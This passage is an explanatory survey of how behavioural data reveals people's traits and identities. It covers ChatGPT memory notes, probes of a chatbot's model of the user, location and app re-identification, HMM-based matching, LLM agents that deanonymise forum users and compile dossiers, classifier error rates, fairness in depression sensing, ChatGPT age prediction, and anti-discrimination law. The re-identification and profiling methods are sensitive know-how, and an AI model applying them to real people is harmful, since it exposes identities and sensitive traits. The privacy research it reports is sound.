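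OpenAI's policy was for ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as race, religion or health, unless the user asked. But 7% of the saved notes contained special category data, most often about health, and 54% of participants had at least one such note. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o did the labelling, and in a check its labels matched the researchers' only 74% of the time.

About half of the notes (52%) described something psychological, usually a wish or preference. Emotions were less common, but one note recorded that the user "has been feeling lonely at times". Such a note may remain after the loneliness has passed, like the baby adverts that continued after a miscarriage.

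GPT-4o judged that 77% of the notes repeated or paraphrased something the user had written rather than inferring anything from it, 14% followed logically from what the user had written, and 9% had weak support or none. In one case a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana". On average, 84% of a note's words appeared somewhere in the user's history, and 47% appeared in the message that prompted the note. The paper describes the 84% as the share of notes directly grounded in what users wrote, but it measures only word overlap, and in a long history many of those words would appear by chance.

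The study doesn't show that ChatGPT secretly writes a psychological profile of every user, although a post on X quoted in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) claims that it caught ChatGPT doing so. Users can read and delete the notes. But deleting a note doesn't necessarily remove the information, because in April 2025 OpenAI also began to let ChatGPT draw on past conversations without saving a note.

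### Do chatbots hold an internal model of the user?

A chatbot could also estimate a user's traits without stating them. Chen and colleagues looked for such estimates in the internal activations of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a specified age group, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After each conversation, they added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and trained probes to predict the trait from the chatbot's activations at that point. On conversations held back for testing, the best probes' accuracy ranged from 94% for gender to 98% for age.

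Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reanalysed the same conversations with a classifier that counts short word patterns and has no access to the chatbot's activations. It was right 92% to 98% of the time, and every score from Chen and colleagues' probes fell within its margin of error. The task was easy because the instructions for writing the conversations required the user's attribute to show. A chatbot's activations inevitably carry information about the words it has processed, so a probe could detect those words even if the chatbot had no internal model of the user. Garg concludes that the probe scores can neither establish nor rule out such a model.

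Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that Garg did not retest. They altered the activations in the direction associated with an attribute and compared the chatbot's answers to 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the versions of the user in at least 93% of cases. When the researchers set socioeconomic status to low, for instance, the chatbot stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and answered that none existed. A word counter can't explain such changes, which show that these directions affect the chatbot's answers. But the researchers made large changes at ten layers of the network, so it is less clear how much the directions matter in an ordinary conversation.

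They also showed the probes' estimates to 19 people as they chatted. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But all 19 participants had degrees, 17 were aged 18 to 34, and 11 were women. If the other two were under 65, a display that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right about 86% of the time. The participants' experiences are more informative than this average. One man saw that the chatbot had classified him as female while it was suggesting dresses to him. The estimate was wrong about him but matched the chatbot's behaviour, as expected if the probe was detecting an assumption that affected the chatbot's replies.

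Real conversations give weaker results. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, asked Kimi K2.6, a much newer and larger model, to estimate seven attributes from single conversations between chatbots and people recruited for research. Only its estimates of gender (58.6% against 49.8%) and English proficiency (70.4% against 58.9%) were more accurate than always giving the most common answer. For education, it was right 33% of the time, while the most common answer would have been right 60% of the time. Probes on two smaller models generally did only slightly better than guessing.

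These were single conversations, while Zaman and Garimella used complete histories, but the longer record seems to have made little difference for gender. Their model was right 76% of the time, 10 percentage points more than the 66% it would have scored by always answering "male". Kimi's advantage was nine points. Zaman and Garimella estimated country best, but it was not among Kimi's seven attributes.

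Neplenbroek and colleagues also found that a chatbot's advice depended more on the topic of the earlier conversation than on who the user was. Younger people talked about job searches more often, and chatbots suggested lower salaries after such conversations. A chatbot can therefore give different groups different advice without inferring which group a user belongs to.

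## How a pattern of behaviour identifies a person

The records used to estimate a person's traits can also identify that person, even after someone has replaced the names with random codes. This is because people have regular habits, and one person's combination of habits rarely matches anyone else's.

Most people spend nearly all their time in a few places. *Tracking Human Mobility Using WiFi Signals* studied students whose phones had detected a median of about 22,000 Wi-Fi routers each. Knowing the positions of 20 routers per student was enough to locate them 90% of the time. Hardly anyone shares all of a person's usual places, even though thousands may share any one of them. If one person in 100 is near a given phone mast at a given hour, four such facts, if independent, would together fit only one person in 100 million. They aren't fully independent, since colleagues may also be neighbours,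 but a few are usually enough to identify someone.

### How few points single someone out

In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each giving a place and a time, singled out 95% of 1.5 million mobile phone users, as Lepri, Staiano and colleagues recount in *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016).

People are only slightly harder to single out in a larger dataset. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, three points singled out 98% of people in a dataset of 100,000 and 93% in a dataset of a million. People are also harder to single out when there is less data about each of them. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out only about 75% of people in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, and that adding more points never raised the share much above 80%. Call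 records contain few locations for people who seldom call, and only 37% of the city's mobile users called often, compared with 80% in the United States.

*Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (Sekara, Mones and Jonsson, 2018) reports a similar result without location data. The data showed only which apps 3.5 million Android users had opened in each month of a year. Knowing the four least popular apps each person had used was enough to single out 91.2% of users, compared with 21.8% for four apps chosen at random. An attacker could look up which apps are rare, but would still have to find out which rare apps a particular person uses.

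### Why a unique record is not yet a name

These studies measured how often a set of points or apps matched only one person's record. The researchers took each set from the record they were trying to single out, and they did not name anyone. The 95% is only the share of users who are unique, although *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* describes it as the accuracy with which mobility data can "de-identify" users.

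To name someone, an attacker needs a second source that includes the person's name and some of the same behaviour. The same article estimates that an attacker who knew people's home and work addresses could identify up to 35% of a network's users from the two phone masts each person used most.

The two sources also rarely agree exactly. A phone company may log the nearest mast, while a customer may post a restaurant review a day after the visit. Habits change too. Sekara and colleagues found that the set of apps a person uses drifts at a roughly constant rate, so a list from last year is a poorer guide to this year's record. A practical matching method therefore has to use probabilities to allow for these differences.

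### Matching a record to a person's past

In outline, the attacker fits a model to each known person's past behaviour and then asks which model makes the unnamed record most likely. If L(k) is the probability of the record under person k's model, Bayes' rule gives:

P(person k | record) = prior(k) × L(k) / Σⱼ prior(j) × L(j)

With an HMM, the forward algorithm also produces L(k), which is the product of the totals used to normalise the probabilities at each step.

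Suppose an unnamed record shows someone going to a swimming pool after work on four of ten weekdays. Anna, one of 1,000 equally likely candidates, has gone on 40% of weekdays in the past, and each of the others on 2%. The record is more likely under Anna's model than under anyone else's by a factor of:

(0.40/0.02)⁴ × (0.60/0.98)⁶ ≈ 8,400

The probability that the record is Anna's is then about 89%. If another candidate swims as often as she does, the probability falls to 47%, and the attacker needs a second habit to tell them apart. With 1.5 million candidates instead of 1,000, and no other keen swimmers, it would be 0.6%. The calculation assumes that the record's owner is among the candidates. If she isn't, the attacker may confidently choose someone else.

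*De-anonymisation of real-world location traces* (2024) used HMMs in this way, building a mobility profile of each target from where they had been and when. It re-identified up to 88% of users in GeoLife, a collection of GPS traces mostly from Beijing, and up to 90% in a set of taxi traces from Rome. According to the abstract, comparable techniques have success rates of 40% to 45%. *Two de-anonymization attacks on real-world location data* (Eshun and Palmieri, 2022) had reached 85% on GeoLife with a similar approach.

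These are the best results under each method. GeoLife has only 182 users, so identifying the right one takes far less evidence than identifying one of a phone company's customers. GPS traces are also much more detailed than call records. The Rome data describe taxis, which go where passengers want, so they are weak evidence about people's private routines.

### Recognising people by their browsing

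*Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing* (Elsaghbini, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to recognise 2,140 people from the websites they visited in October 2018. Given one short session, it chose the right person 89.8% of the time.

The test was much easier than a real attack. The inputs included each user's demographic details, which never changed. They also included a comparison with the same user's previous session, which an attacker could make only if they already knew that both sessions came from one person. A session ended after a pause of two seconds, so some sessions may consist of a single page and the other sites it loads automatically.

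Elsaghbini and colleagues kept only each user's first 50 sessions and split them at random between training and testing. Users averaged more than 30 sessions a day even when a session could include pauses of up to 30 seconds, so 50 of the shorter sessions would cover less than two days for an average user. The researchers call their result an upper bound. It suggests that browsing from the same day or two is easy to link, but it doesn't show that anyone could recognise the same people a month later.

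### When separately protected releases are read together

A company that publishes location data can hide each exact position inside a larger region. If every region covers at least 20 grid squares, someone who knows nothing else has at most a 5% chance of guessing the right square. *Learning to Attack* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) examined whether this protection holds when an attacker reads the regions in order.

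They give the example of a tourist in Washington. The tourist's first region includes the White House and many other places, so it reveals little. The next region includes the Capitol, which tourists often visit just before or after the White House. Suppose the first region alone gives a 5% probability that the tourist was at the White House, and people there are ten times as likely to go on to the Capitol's region as people elsewhere in the first region. Seeing the tourist in the second region then raises that probability to 10/(10 + 19), or 34%. As with smoothing, a later observation changes the estimate of an earlier state.

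To automate this, Cui and colleagues built an HMM in which the true squares are the hidden states and the published regions are the observations. They fitted it with the Baum–Welch algorithm, so the attacker needed no examples of true locations. They also adjusted the model according to how closely its estimates would reproduce the published regions, and ran it over the sequences forwards and backwards.

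On two real and two synthetic datasets, the average distance between the model's guess and the true location was 22% to 31% smaller than for a random guess within each region. The largest error in each sequence barely changed on three of the four datasets. Without one of the adjustments, the model did worse than random guessing on three datasets.

Some of the gain may not come from the sequence. The attacker assumed that each region was centred on the true location, which is roughly how the publisher had drawn it. Guessing the middle of every region might therefore also beat a random guess, but the main comparison doesn't include that option. Successive movements are related, so the order of the releases can reveal information, but the experiment doesn't establish how much.

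### Models that memorise people's routes

A company can also leak its records without publishing them, by offering a model trained on them. Navigation and recommendation services use such models to predict where a user will go next. If someone types in a commuter's workplace, the model might predict that commuter's actual route home, or a clinic the commuter visits after work.

In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) used phone data from Shenzhen, Shanghai and a Japanese city to test whether models learn individual trajectories as well as general patterns of movement. They trained models on 2,000 three-day trajectories from each dataset, then compared each training trajectory with a group of others that the model had not seen, which followed a similar pattern in different places. A model that had learned only the general pattern should rate the training trajectory about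 as likely as the others, and so place it in the top tenth of its group about 10% of the time. A standard recurrent network placed it in the top tenth for 67% of trajectories in Shenzhen, 22% in Shanghai and 89% in the Japanese city.

Part of this preference may arise because some places were missing from the small training sample, since a model will rate any route through an unfamiliar place as unlikely. The Japanese dataset has more than 30,000 locations, so this could matter most there. A company's model, trained on many more people, might show a weaker effect. But Kouam and colleagues also found that the more strongly a model had memorised a trajectory, the fewer attempts it took to extract it.

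In the Shenzhen data, the model's memorisation was strongest for people with repetitive routines and weakest for people whose movements varied more. Even a simple Markov chain, which predicts the next location from the previous two, memorised trajectories, so choosing a smaller or older type of model does not reliably protect people.

### AI agents as investigators

Many people have been safe from re-identification mainly because nobody would spend hours investigating them. AI agents can search the web and follow up what they find without supervision, so such an investigation now takes much less human effort.

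*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 338 accounts from the technology forum Hacker News whose owners had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of what each person had written. The agent correctly named 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These people weren't trying to hide their identities, so the agent would probably identify a smaller share of people who are.

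The researchers also built a system that used language models to match Hacker News accounts to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles. At 99% precision, the system found 45.1% of the matches, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of an older method. The older method needs structured data such as film ratings, but a language model can work directly from ordinary posts.

*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, December 2026) reported that agents matched professional investigators, at one-eighteenth of the cost, in answering intrusive questions about the family, relationships and location of consenting participants. According to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, three investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about seven volunteers. The investigators worked for about four hours and scored 55%, at an average cost of $284. The agent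 reached the same score for $16, and 78% for $70.

The exact ratio is uncertain because there were so few investigators and volunteers. The investigators also had to work online, although they can normally visit places and interview people. Even so, the agent would have to cost many times more before investigating an ordinary person became expensive again.

The agent also wrote full dossiers, at about $100 each, using only sources that anyone can query. Paleka and colleagues report that it sometimes inferred a person's time zone from the sequence of times when they saved changes to software, which few people would think of as location data. One volunteer's dossier gave a home address that the volunteer believed was nowhere online.

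The 89 volunteers who read their dossiers gave them an average accuracy rating of 8.2 out of 10, but 97% found at least one mistake. In one case, the agent found a Facebook account that a family had made for its cat and identified it as the volunteer's sister. A reader who didn't know the family could easily believe this, because so much else in the dossier was true.

### How a name and an attribute reveal each other

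Lermen and colleagues describe de-anonymisation as profiling an unknown person and then matching the profile to a known person. Inferring attributes is therefore often a step towards identifying someone, and knowing their name makes further attributes easier to find.

Suppose an unnamed phone record shows a stay of about four hours at a dialysis clinic three times a week. This suggests that the phone belongs to a patient, since a nurse would usually stay longer and a visitor would probably come less regularly. At night, the phone is on a street with 200 residents. A neighbour who sees the record and knows of only one person there with kidney failure can guess whose it is. The inferred illness has helped to identify the patient, and the neighbour can also see everywhere else the patient goes, including a mosque every Friday.

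Identifying a person's record can also reveal their sensitive traits. A colleague who recognises the record from the patient's home and workplace learns about the illness and the religion from the rest of it. The person making the match may also be a stranger, because data brokers sell location records to buyers that include public agencies. The US Federal Trade Commission has sued brokers over data that can expose visits to sensitive places. Deleting the clinic from the record may not hide the illness, because three regular gaps a week, always beginning and ending near the same hospital, could still suggest dialysis.

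Mistakes can reinforce each other in the same way. If the phone belongs to a volunteer who drives a patient to the clinic and waits, an analyst may wrongly infer that the phone's owner has kidney failure and then look for a resident who does. The analyst would link that resident to the volunteer's movements, and the apparent match would make the false diagnosis look correct.

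## Where the estimates fail, and for whom

When an attribute is rare, a model that looks accurate can be wrong about most of the people it flags, as in the pregnancy example.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a model has a sensitivity (another name for recall) of 90%. Its specificity is 95%, which means that it correctly leaves 95% of the people without the attribute unflagged. If 2% of 10,000 people have the attribute, the model flags 180 of those 200 people and 490 of the remaining 9,800:

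share of flagged people who have the attribute = 180 / (180 + 490) ≈ 27%

A flag multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 49 by 0.90/0.05 = 18. This multiplier would have to exceed 49 for a flag to be right more often than not, so a model with 90% sensitivity could wrongly flag no more than about 1.8% of the people without the attribute.

The analyst can raise the share by moving the threshold. The table assumes that the scores of people with and without the attribute follow bell curves of equal width.

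| Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 190 | 980 | 16% |
| 90% | 95% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 73% | 99% | 145 | 98 | 60% |
| 43% | 99.9% | 87 | 10 | 90% |

All four rows describe the same model, with an AUROC of 0.98. Someone who knows only the AUROC can't tell which row applies.

Even with the base rate and the number of people flagged, the AUROC doesn't determine how many of those flagged have the attribute. Suppose one model ranks half of the 200 people with the attribute above everyone else, and the other half above 96% of the people without it. A second model ranks all 200 above 98% of the people without the attribute, but below the remaining 2%. Both models have an AUROC of 0.98, but the 100 highest-scoring people all have the attribute under the first model, and none of them do under the second.

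### How errors arise

Analysts measure error rates by comparing estimates with labels, but the labels can be wrong too. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups are depressed, but doctors have diagnosed 80 in the first group and only 40 in the second, where fewer people see a doctor. A model that reproduced the diagnoses perfectly would have a measured error rate of zero, yet it would miss 20 depressed people in the first group and 60 in the second.

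Results also change when a company moves a model to a new population, partly because the base rate may differ and partly because the same behaviour may mean something else there. Using a phone at 4 a.m. may be a sign of insomnia in an office worker, but not in a nurse on a night shift.

When two people share a device or an account, the model treats them as one person. In the earlier shop example, customers with a fixed trait showed a signal in 30% of weeks and other customers in 10%. If one person with the trait and one without take turns doing the weekly shop on the same loyalty card, the signal appears in about 20% of weeks. A year of shopping adds about 1 nat of evidence for the trait on average, compared with 8 for someone with the trait who shops alone. Random variation over the year is about four times as large as that 1 nat, so the shop's conclusion depends mostly on chance, and either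 conclusion is wrong about one of the two people.

Habits can change for reasons unrelated to the hidden state. The shop assumed that 5% of customers who aren't pregnant buy unscented lotion in a given month. Suppose a half-price offer raises that to 15%, while the figure for pregnant customers stays at 30%. A purchase then raises the probability of pregnancy from 2% to only 4%, but the model will still give 11% until someone updates it.

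Counting correlated signals as independent also adds wrong flags. If the shop counts each purchase twice, once from the till and once from the loyalty app, its estimate for a customer passes 50% when the signal appears in three of the eight weeks, rather than five. The shop would then flag about 463 of its 10,000 customers instead of 16, and only 90 of the 463 would have the trait.

An estimate can also change the behaviour on which the next estimate depends. Suppose the shop gives a customer an 11% probability of being pregnant and sends her a voucher for lotion, which she uses. By the shop's usual figures, a pregnant customer is six times as likely as other customers to buy lotion, so the shop raises the probability to 42%. But if 40% of pregnant customers and 20% of the rest would use the voucher, the correct probability is 20%. The shop's estimate is too high because it ignores the voucher's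 effect on purchases, and sending more vouchers would make the error worse. Feedback can also remove evidence, since a shop that stops sending her offers for wine is less likely to see her buy any.

### Depression sensing in different groups

The estimates are wrong more often for some groups than for others. In *Illuminating the Unseen*, Zhang, Das Swain and colleagues (2024) examined whether eight published algorithms for detecting depression worked equally well for different groups of students. The data covered about 500 students at one institution, over ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. Phones and Fitbits recorded the students' sleep, movement, phone use and calls around the clock.

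The algorithms had to identify students with at least mild symptoms of depression. The labels came from a questionnaire that students completed once, at the end of term. A student who was depressed in the third week and had recovered by the tenth would probably be labelled not depressed.

The researchers compared students by gender, race, immigration status, sexual orientation and whether they were first-generation college students. They dropped disability because too few students reported one. They looked for differences between groups in accuracy, the false negative rate (the share of depressed students the algorithm missed) and the false positive rate (the share of other students it wrongly flagged). They did not expect an algorithm to flag the same share of every group, because depression was more common among immigrants, first-generation students and students who weren't men.

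Every algorithm showed a statistically significant gap for at least some attributes, though the more accurate algorithms tended to have fewer gaps. One of the two best had no significant gaps in accuracy or false positive rate, but its false negative rate differed between first-generation students and others.

The size of the gaps is unclear because the paper's main results table doesn't show how much more often an algorithm failed one group than another. The paper labels the table's numbers as adjusted p-values, but they appear to be the cut-offs that the study's correction for multiple testing assigns to five ranked results. Apart from ties, each set of five comparisons contains exactly the cut-off values 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05.

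Most of the algorithms also worked poorly for students in general. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 50%. Six of the eight algorithms scored between 50% and 61% every year, and the two best scored between 67% and 83%. Weak algorithms can produce misleading gaps in accuracy between groups. An algorithm that flags almost nobody as depressed will be less accurate in whichever group has more depression, even if it misses the same share of depressed students in every group.

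The gaps also varied with the year of the data. They were smaller in 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pandemic's effect on students overshadowed other differences. The two best algorithms were also at their most accurate that year, which may explain part of the change. Whatever the cause, an algorithm may pass a fairness test one year and fail it the next.

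Physical surroundings may matter too. The paper also tested a model that predicted how engaged 23 pupils at a private school were in class. Gender made no detectable difference, but the mean squared error for emotional engagement was 0.63 for pupils comfortable with the temperature, 0.74 for those who wanted it warmer and 0.82 for those who wanted it cooler. The researchers suggest that people without air conditioning, who are often poorer, might get worse estimates. That is plausible, but the study is too small to establish it, and its significance test examined only whether predictions were too high or too low on average, not how large the errors were.

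Correcting one gap can widen others. The researchers gave one of the two best algorithms each student's first-generation status in both training and testing. The gap between first-generation students and others disappeared, but fairness by gender and sexual orientation seemed to get worse. Most studies would not detect such a trade-off. According to a review that Zhang and colleagues cite, only 5% of sensing studies from 2018 to 2022 examined harms to people with sensitive attributes, and 90% of those considered only gender and age.

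### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026 to identify accounts that probably belong to people under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the account's age, the times of day the user is typically active, changes in usage over time and the user's stated age. If OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it gives them a more restricted version of ChatGPT.

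This default makes sense if missing a teenager is much worse than restricting an adult. If missing a teenager is nine times as bad, for example, the best rule is to restrict everyone with at least a 10% probability of being under 18. Nine in ten people right at that threshold would be adults.

IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026) reports that OpenAI published further details on 7 October. The system may also use the topics a person often discusses, and can classify someone as a teenager even if they gave an adult's date of birth. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, explains that predictions can change over time, so someone who has used the adult version may later lose access to it.

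The help page gives no error rates. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so that would be about 12 million people. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

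The 12% doesn't measure how many adults ChatGPT treats as teenagers. Even a low error rate among adults would affect many people, because adults far outnumber teenagers. Suppose ChatGPT has 900 million adult users and correctly identifies 88 million of 100 million teenagers. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the adults, it would put 45 million of them in the teen version, where they would make up about a third of users. If it flagged 1%, it would put 9 million there. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adults treated as teenagers, but gives no count.

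Researchers at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested whether ChatGPT would detect users who appeared to be teenagers (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this age in a reply, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

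The test doesn't provide an error rate, because the testers were only posing as teenagers and other signals from their accounts may have suggested they were adults. According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), OpenAI objected that the group's testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work. Still, the system did not act within the week on a repeated statement of age, which is much stronger evidence than the time of day when someone logs on.

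Adults whom the system wrongly flags can appeal, but they have to provide more data. Persona, an outside company, may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. One user quoted by TechRadar called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies". Persona deletes the selfies and IDs within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. An appeal may therefore replace an estimate based on behaviour with one based on a face.

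OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it. But the option to verify doesn't appear in the settings of accounts already classified as adult, so some adults may be unable to opt out this way until the system misclassifies them as minors. They can still email OpenAI to object.

The system may also reinforce its own errors. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the version that such users have received since August, which can redirect homework questions to a step-by-step study mode and restricts romantic and violent role play. An adult placed there by mistake will have fewer of the conversations that could identify them as an adult, so their later record may look more like a teenager's. The help page mentions no correction for this.

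### Exposure and misclassification

A correct estimate can harm someone by exposing a fact they have not disclosed. If the estimate is wrong, it can lead others to treat the person as having a trait they don't have. For example, a language model might classify a woman as a man because she asks about Linux.

Higher accuracy reduces the second harm, being wrongly flagged, but increases the first, exposure. Suppose a better model has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99.9%. Among the same 10,000 people, it would wrongly flag about 10 instead of 490, and correctly flag 198 instead of 180. Each correctly flagged person would also be more exposed, because they can plausibly deny the trait when only 27% of flags are right, but few people will believe them when 95% are.

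A more accurate estimate is also more worth using. An insurer might ignore a list that is 27% correct but pay for one that is 95% correct. If the better model's owner applies it to 100 times as many people, it will wrongly flag about 980 of them, twice as many as the old model did, even though each person's risk of being wrongly flagged is much lower.

Some wrong estimates do the same damage as correct ones. In a country that punishes homosexuality, a straight man whom a model labels gay may be in as much danger as a gay man. Failing to flag someone can also be harmful, for instance when a depressed student gets no offer of help.

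More data can make an algorithm's accuracy more equal across groups, but it can also reduce privacy. If an algorithm misses depression more often in immigrant students, researchers can retrain it on more of their records and questionnaire answers. It will then miss fewer of these students, so whoever runs it will know about more of their illnesses. That may help the students if a counselling service runs the algorithm, but harm them if the university uses it to decide who should take a leave of absence.

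## How estimates lead to unequal treatment by companies

A company's estimates can lead it to treat groups unequally in three ways. It can infer a trait and deliberately treat people differently because of it. It can use a model that never receives the trait but relies on a proxy, meaning behaviour correlated with it. Or it can set software to maximise clicks or profit, and the software may start serving two groups differently because that improves the result.

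An insurer that uses step counts to avoid customers with diabetes is acting deliberately, because somebody chose the trait, collected the labels and wrote the rule. A company can also end up avoiding these customers without anyone choosing to, if its system relies on data that happens to correlate with diabetes or optimises for some other goal.

### A lender that never sees the trait

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups and refuses everyone whose phone shows regular activity at night. In group A, 40% of applicants are regularly active at night, and in group B 10% are.

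| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Active at night, refused | 400 | 100 |
| Not active at night, approved | 600 | 900 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 90% |

The ratio of the approval rates is 0.60/0.90 = 0.67. US agencies that enforce employment discrimination law use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate usually counts as a sign of adverse impact. The rule concerns hiring and sets no legal limit for loans, but it gives a sense of how large the gap is.

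Deleting the column that records each applicant's group changes nothing, because the lender's rule never used it. If the lender trains a model instead of writing a rule, deleting the column can create the unequal treatment. Suppose that 12% of group A and 4% of group B default, perhaps because group A has lower incomes, and that within each group people who are active at night default no more often than anyone else. The 500 night-active applicants (400 from A and 100 from B) would have 48 + 4 = 52 defaults, or 10.4%. The other 1,500 (600 from A and 900 from B) would have 72 + 36 = 108, or 7.2%. A model trained with the group column would learn that night-time activity adds no information about default. Without the column, it would treat night-time activity as a sign of risk.

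Removing night-time activity as well may not help if other behaviour carries the same information. A night-active applicant in this example has an 80% chance of belonging to group A. If the applicant also showed a second, conditionally independent signal with the same frequencies, that chance would rise to 94%.

### An optimiser that learns whom to serve

A platform that earns money from clicks has reason to show each advert to the people most likely to click on it. Suppose an employer asks a platform to advertise a mechanic's job to a group with equal numbers of men and women. The platform's predictions of interest follow equally wide bell curves for the two sexes, but the men's average is half a standard deviation higher. Although the curves overlap heavily, if the employer's budget covers a tenth of the group and the platform picks the highest scores, 71% of the audience will be men. If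 the budget covers only 1%, about 80% will be men. The platform then learns mostly from men's clicks, which may preserve the imbalance.

Bidding software can work with very little information about each person. *Abacus* (Castro, Betlei and colleagues, 2026) used records from the advertising company Criteo that contained only the type and time of each event, with nine types in all. Its best network compressed up to 50 events into eight numbers and predicted purchases with an AUROC of 0.75. Bidding software can use such a prediction to decide within milliseconds how much to offer to show someone an advert. The study did not test whether its predictions differed by gender or ethnicity, and the records contained no labels for either.

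Recommendation systems can learn group differences in the same way. Liu, Wu and Zhu (2025), in *Alleviating User-Sensitive Bias with Fair Generative Sequential Recommendation Model*, give the example of a film service that recommends thrillers to men and romances to women because users of the same gender tend to behave alike. To reduce this bias, they train a second network to recognise gender or age from a user's history. During training, they add noise to the history until the second network's confidence falls to 50% or a step limit is reached. They also penalise overlap between the system's representations of a user's interests and of the sensitive traits. They report gains in both accuracy and fairness on three datasets. However, the second network has to learn from users whose gender or age is known, so a company without such data can't apply the method.

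### Direct and indirect discrimination

Under EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

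The nearest American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and usually requires intent. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group more than others. A company can defend such a practice as a business necessity, but the defence can fail if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

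Acting deliberately on an inferred characteristic is normally direct discrimination, while using proxies or optimisers more often raises questions of indirect discrimination. To justify using night-time activity, the lender in the example would have to show that it predicts default and that no milder test would do. The lender could not show this, because the activity does not predict default within either group, but it would need to know the applicants' groups to discover that. Some proxies, though, are so closely tied to a characteristic that using them counts as direct discrimination. Under EU law, an employer who bought a pregnancy score and rejected women who scored high would be discriminating directly on grounds of sex.

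Legal protection also depends on the setting. EU directives prohibit discrimination based on ethnicity or sex both at work and in the supply of goods and services, but they prohibit discrimination based on religion, disability, age or sexual orientation only at work. Many member states' own laws go further.

In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in April 2025 that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give such cases low priority. Individuals can still sue over jobs and housing, because an executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it. States can also still enforce their own laws. Disparate impact has a weaker basis in lending, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not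 mention it explicitly. In November 2025, the federal consumer-finance regulator proposed excluding it from the rules that implement the act.

### People outside the group who suffer with it

The lender also refuses 100 people from group B. Some people in this position may have a claim for discrimination by association, unfavourable treatment because of somebody else's characteristic. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice held that the law can protect a mother whose employer treats her badly because her child is disabled.

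In 2015 the court went further in a case from the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. An electricity company had mounted its meters at least six metres up in a district where most residents were Roma, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. A shopkeeper there complained, and the court held that the ban on ethnic discrimination could protect her even if she was not Roma, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours. By that reasoning, if group A were an ethnic group, the refused applicants from group B might also have a claim.

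Direct discrimination depends on the reason for the treatment, so a company can directly discriminate against someone whom a model has wrongly assigned to a group. For example, an employer might reject a straight man because a model has labelled him gay. British law covers people wrongly perceived to have a protected characteristic, and US disability law expressly covers people whom an employer regards as disabled. American courts have disagreed about whether federal employment law protects someone whose race or religion an employer has mistaken.

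Even a person with a good claim first has to find out about the unequal treatment. A refused borrower at least knows about the refusal, but someone who was never shown a job advert usually doesn't know it existed.

### Who sees an advert on Facebook

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over housing adverts and settled with it the same day. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the complaint challenged three parts of the advertising system:

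- Advertisers could use race, religion, disability and other protected characteristics to decide which users were eligible to see an advert.
- A tool called Special Ad Audience, earlier known as Lookalike Audience, found users who resembled a group that the advertiser had chosen, and its algorithm could take such characteristics into account.
- Delivery algorithms that relied partly on these characteristics decided which eligible users actually saw the advert.

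The government alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on the allegations. Meta agreed to stop using the audience tool for housing adverts, to remove targeting options related to the protected characteristics, and to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. Engadget's *Meta settles US lawsuit over housing discrimination* reports that Meta also retired the tool for job and credit adverts, although the lawsuit did not concern job adverts.

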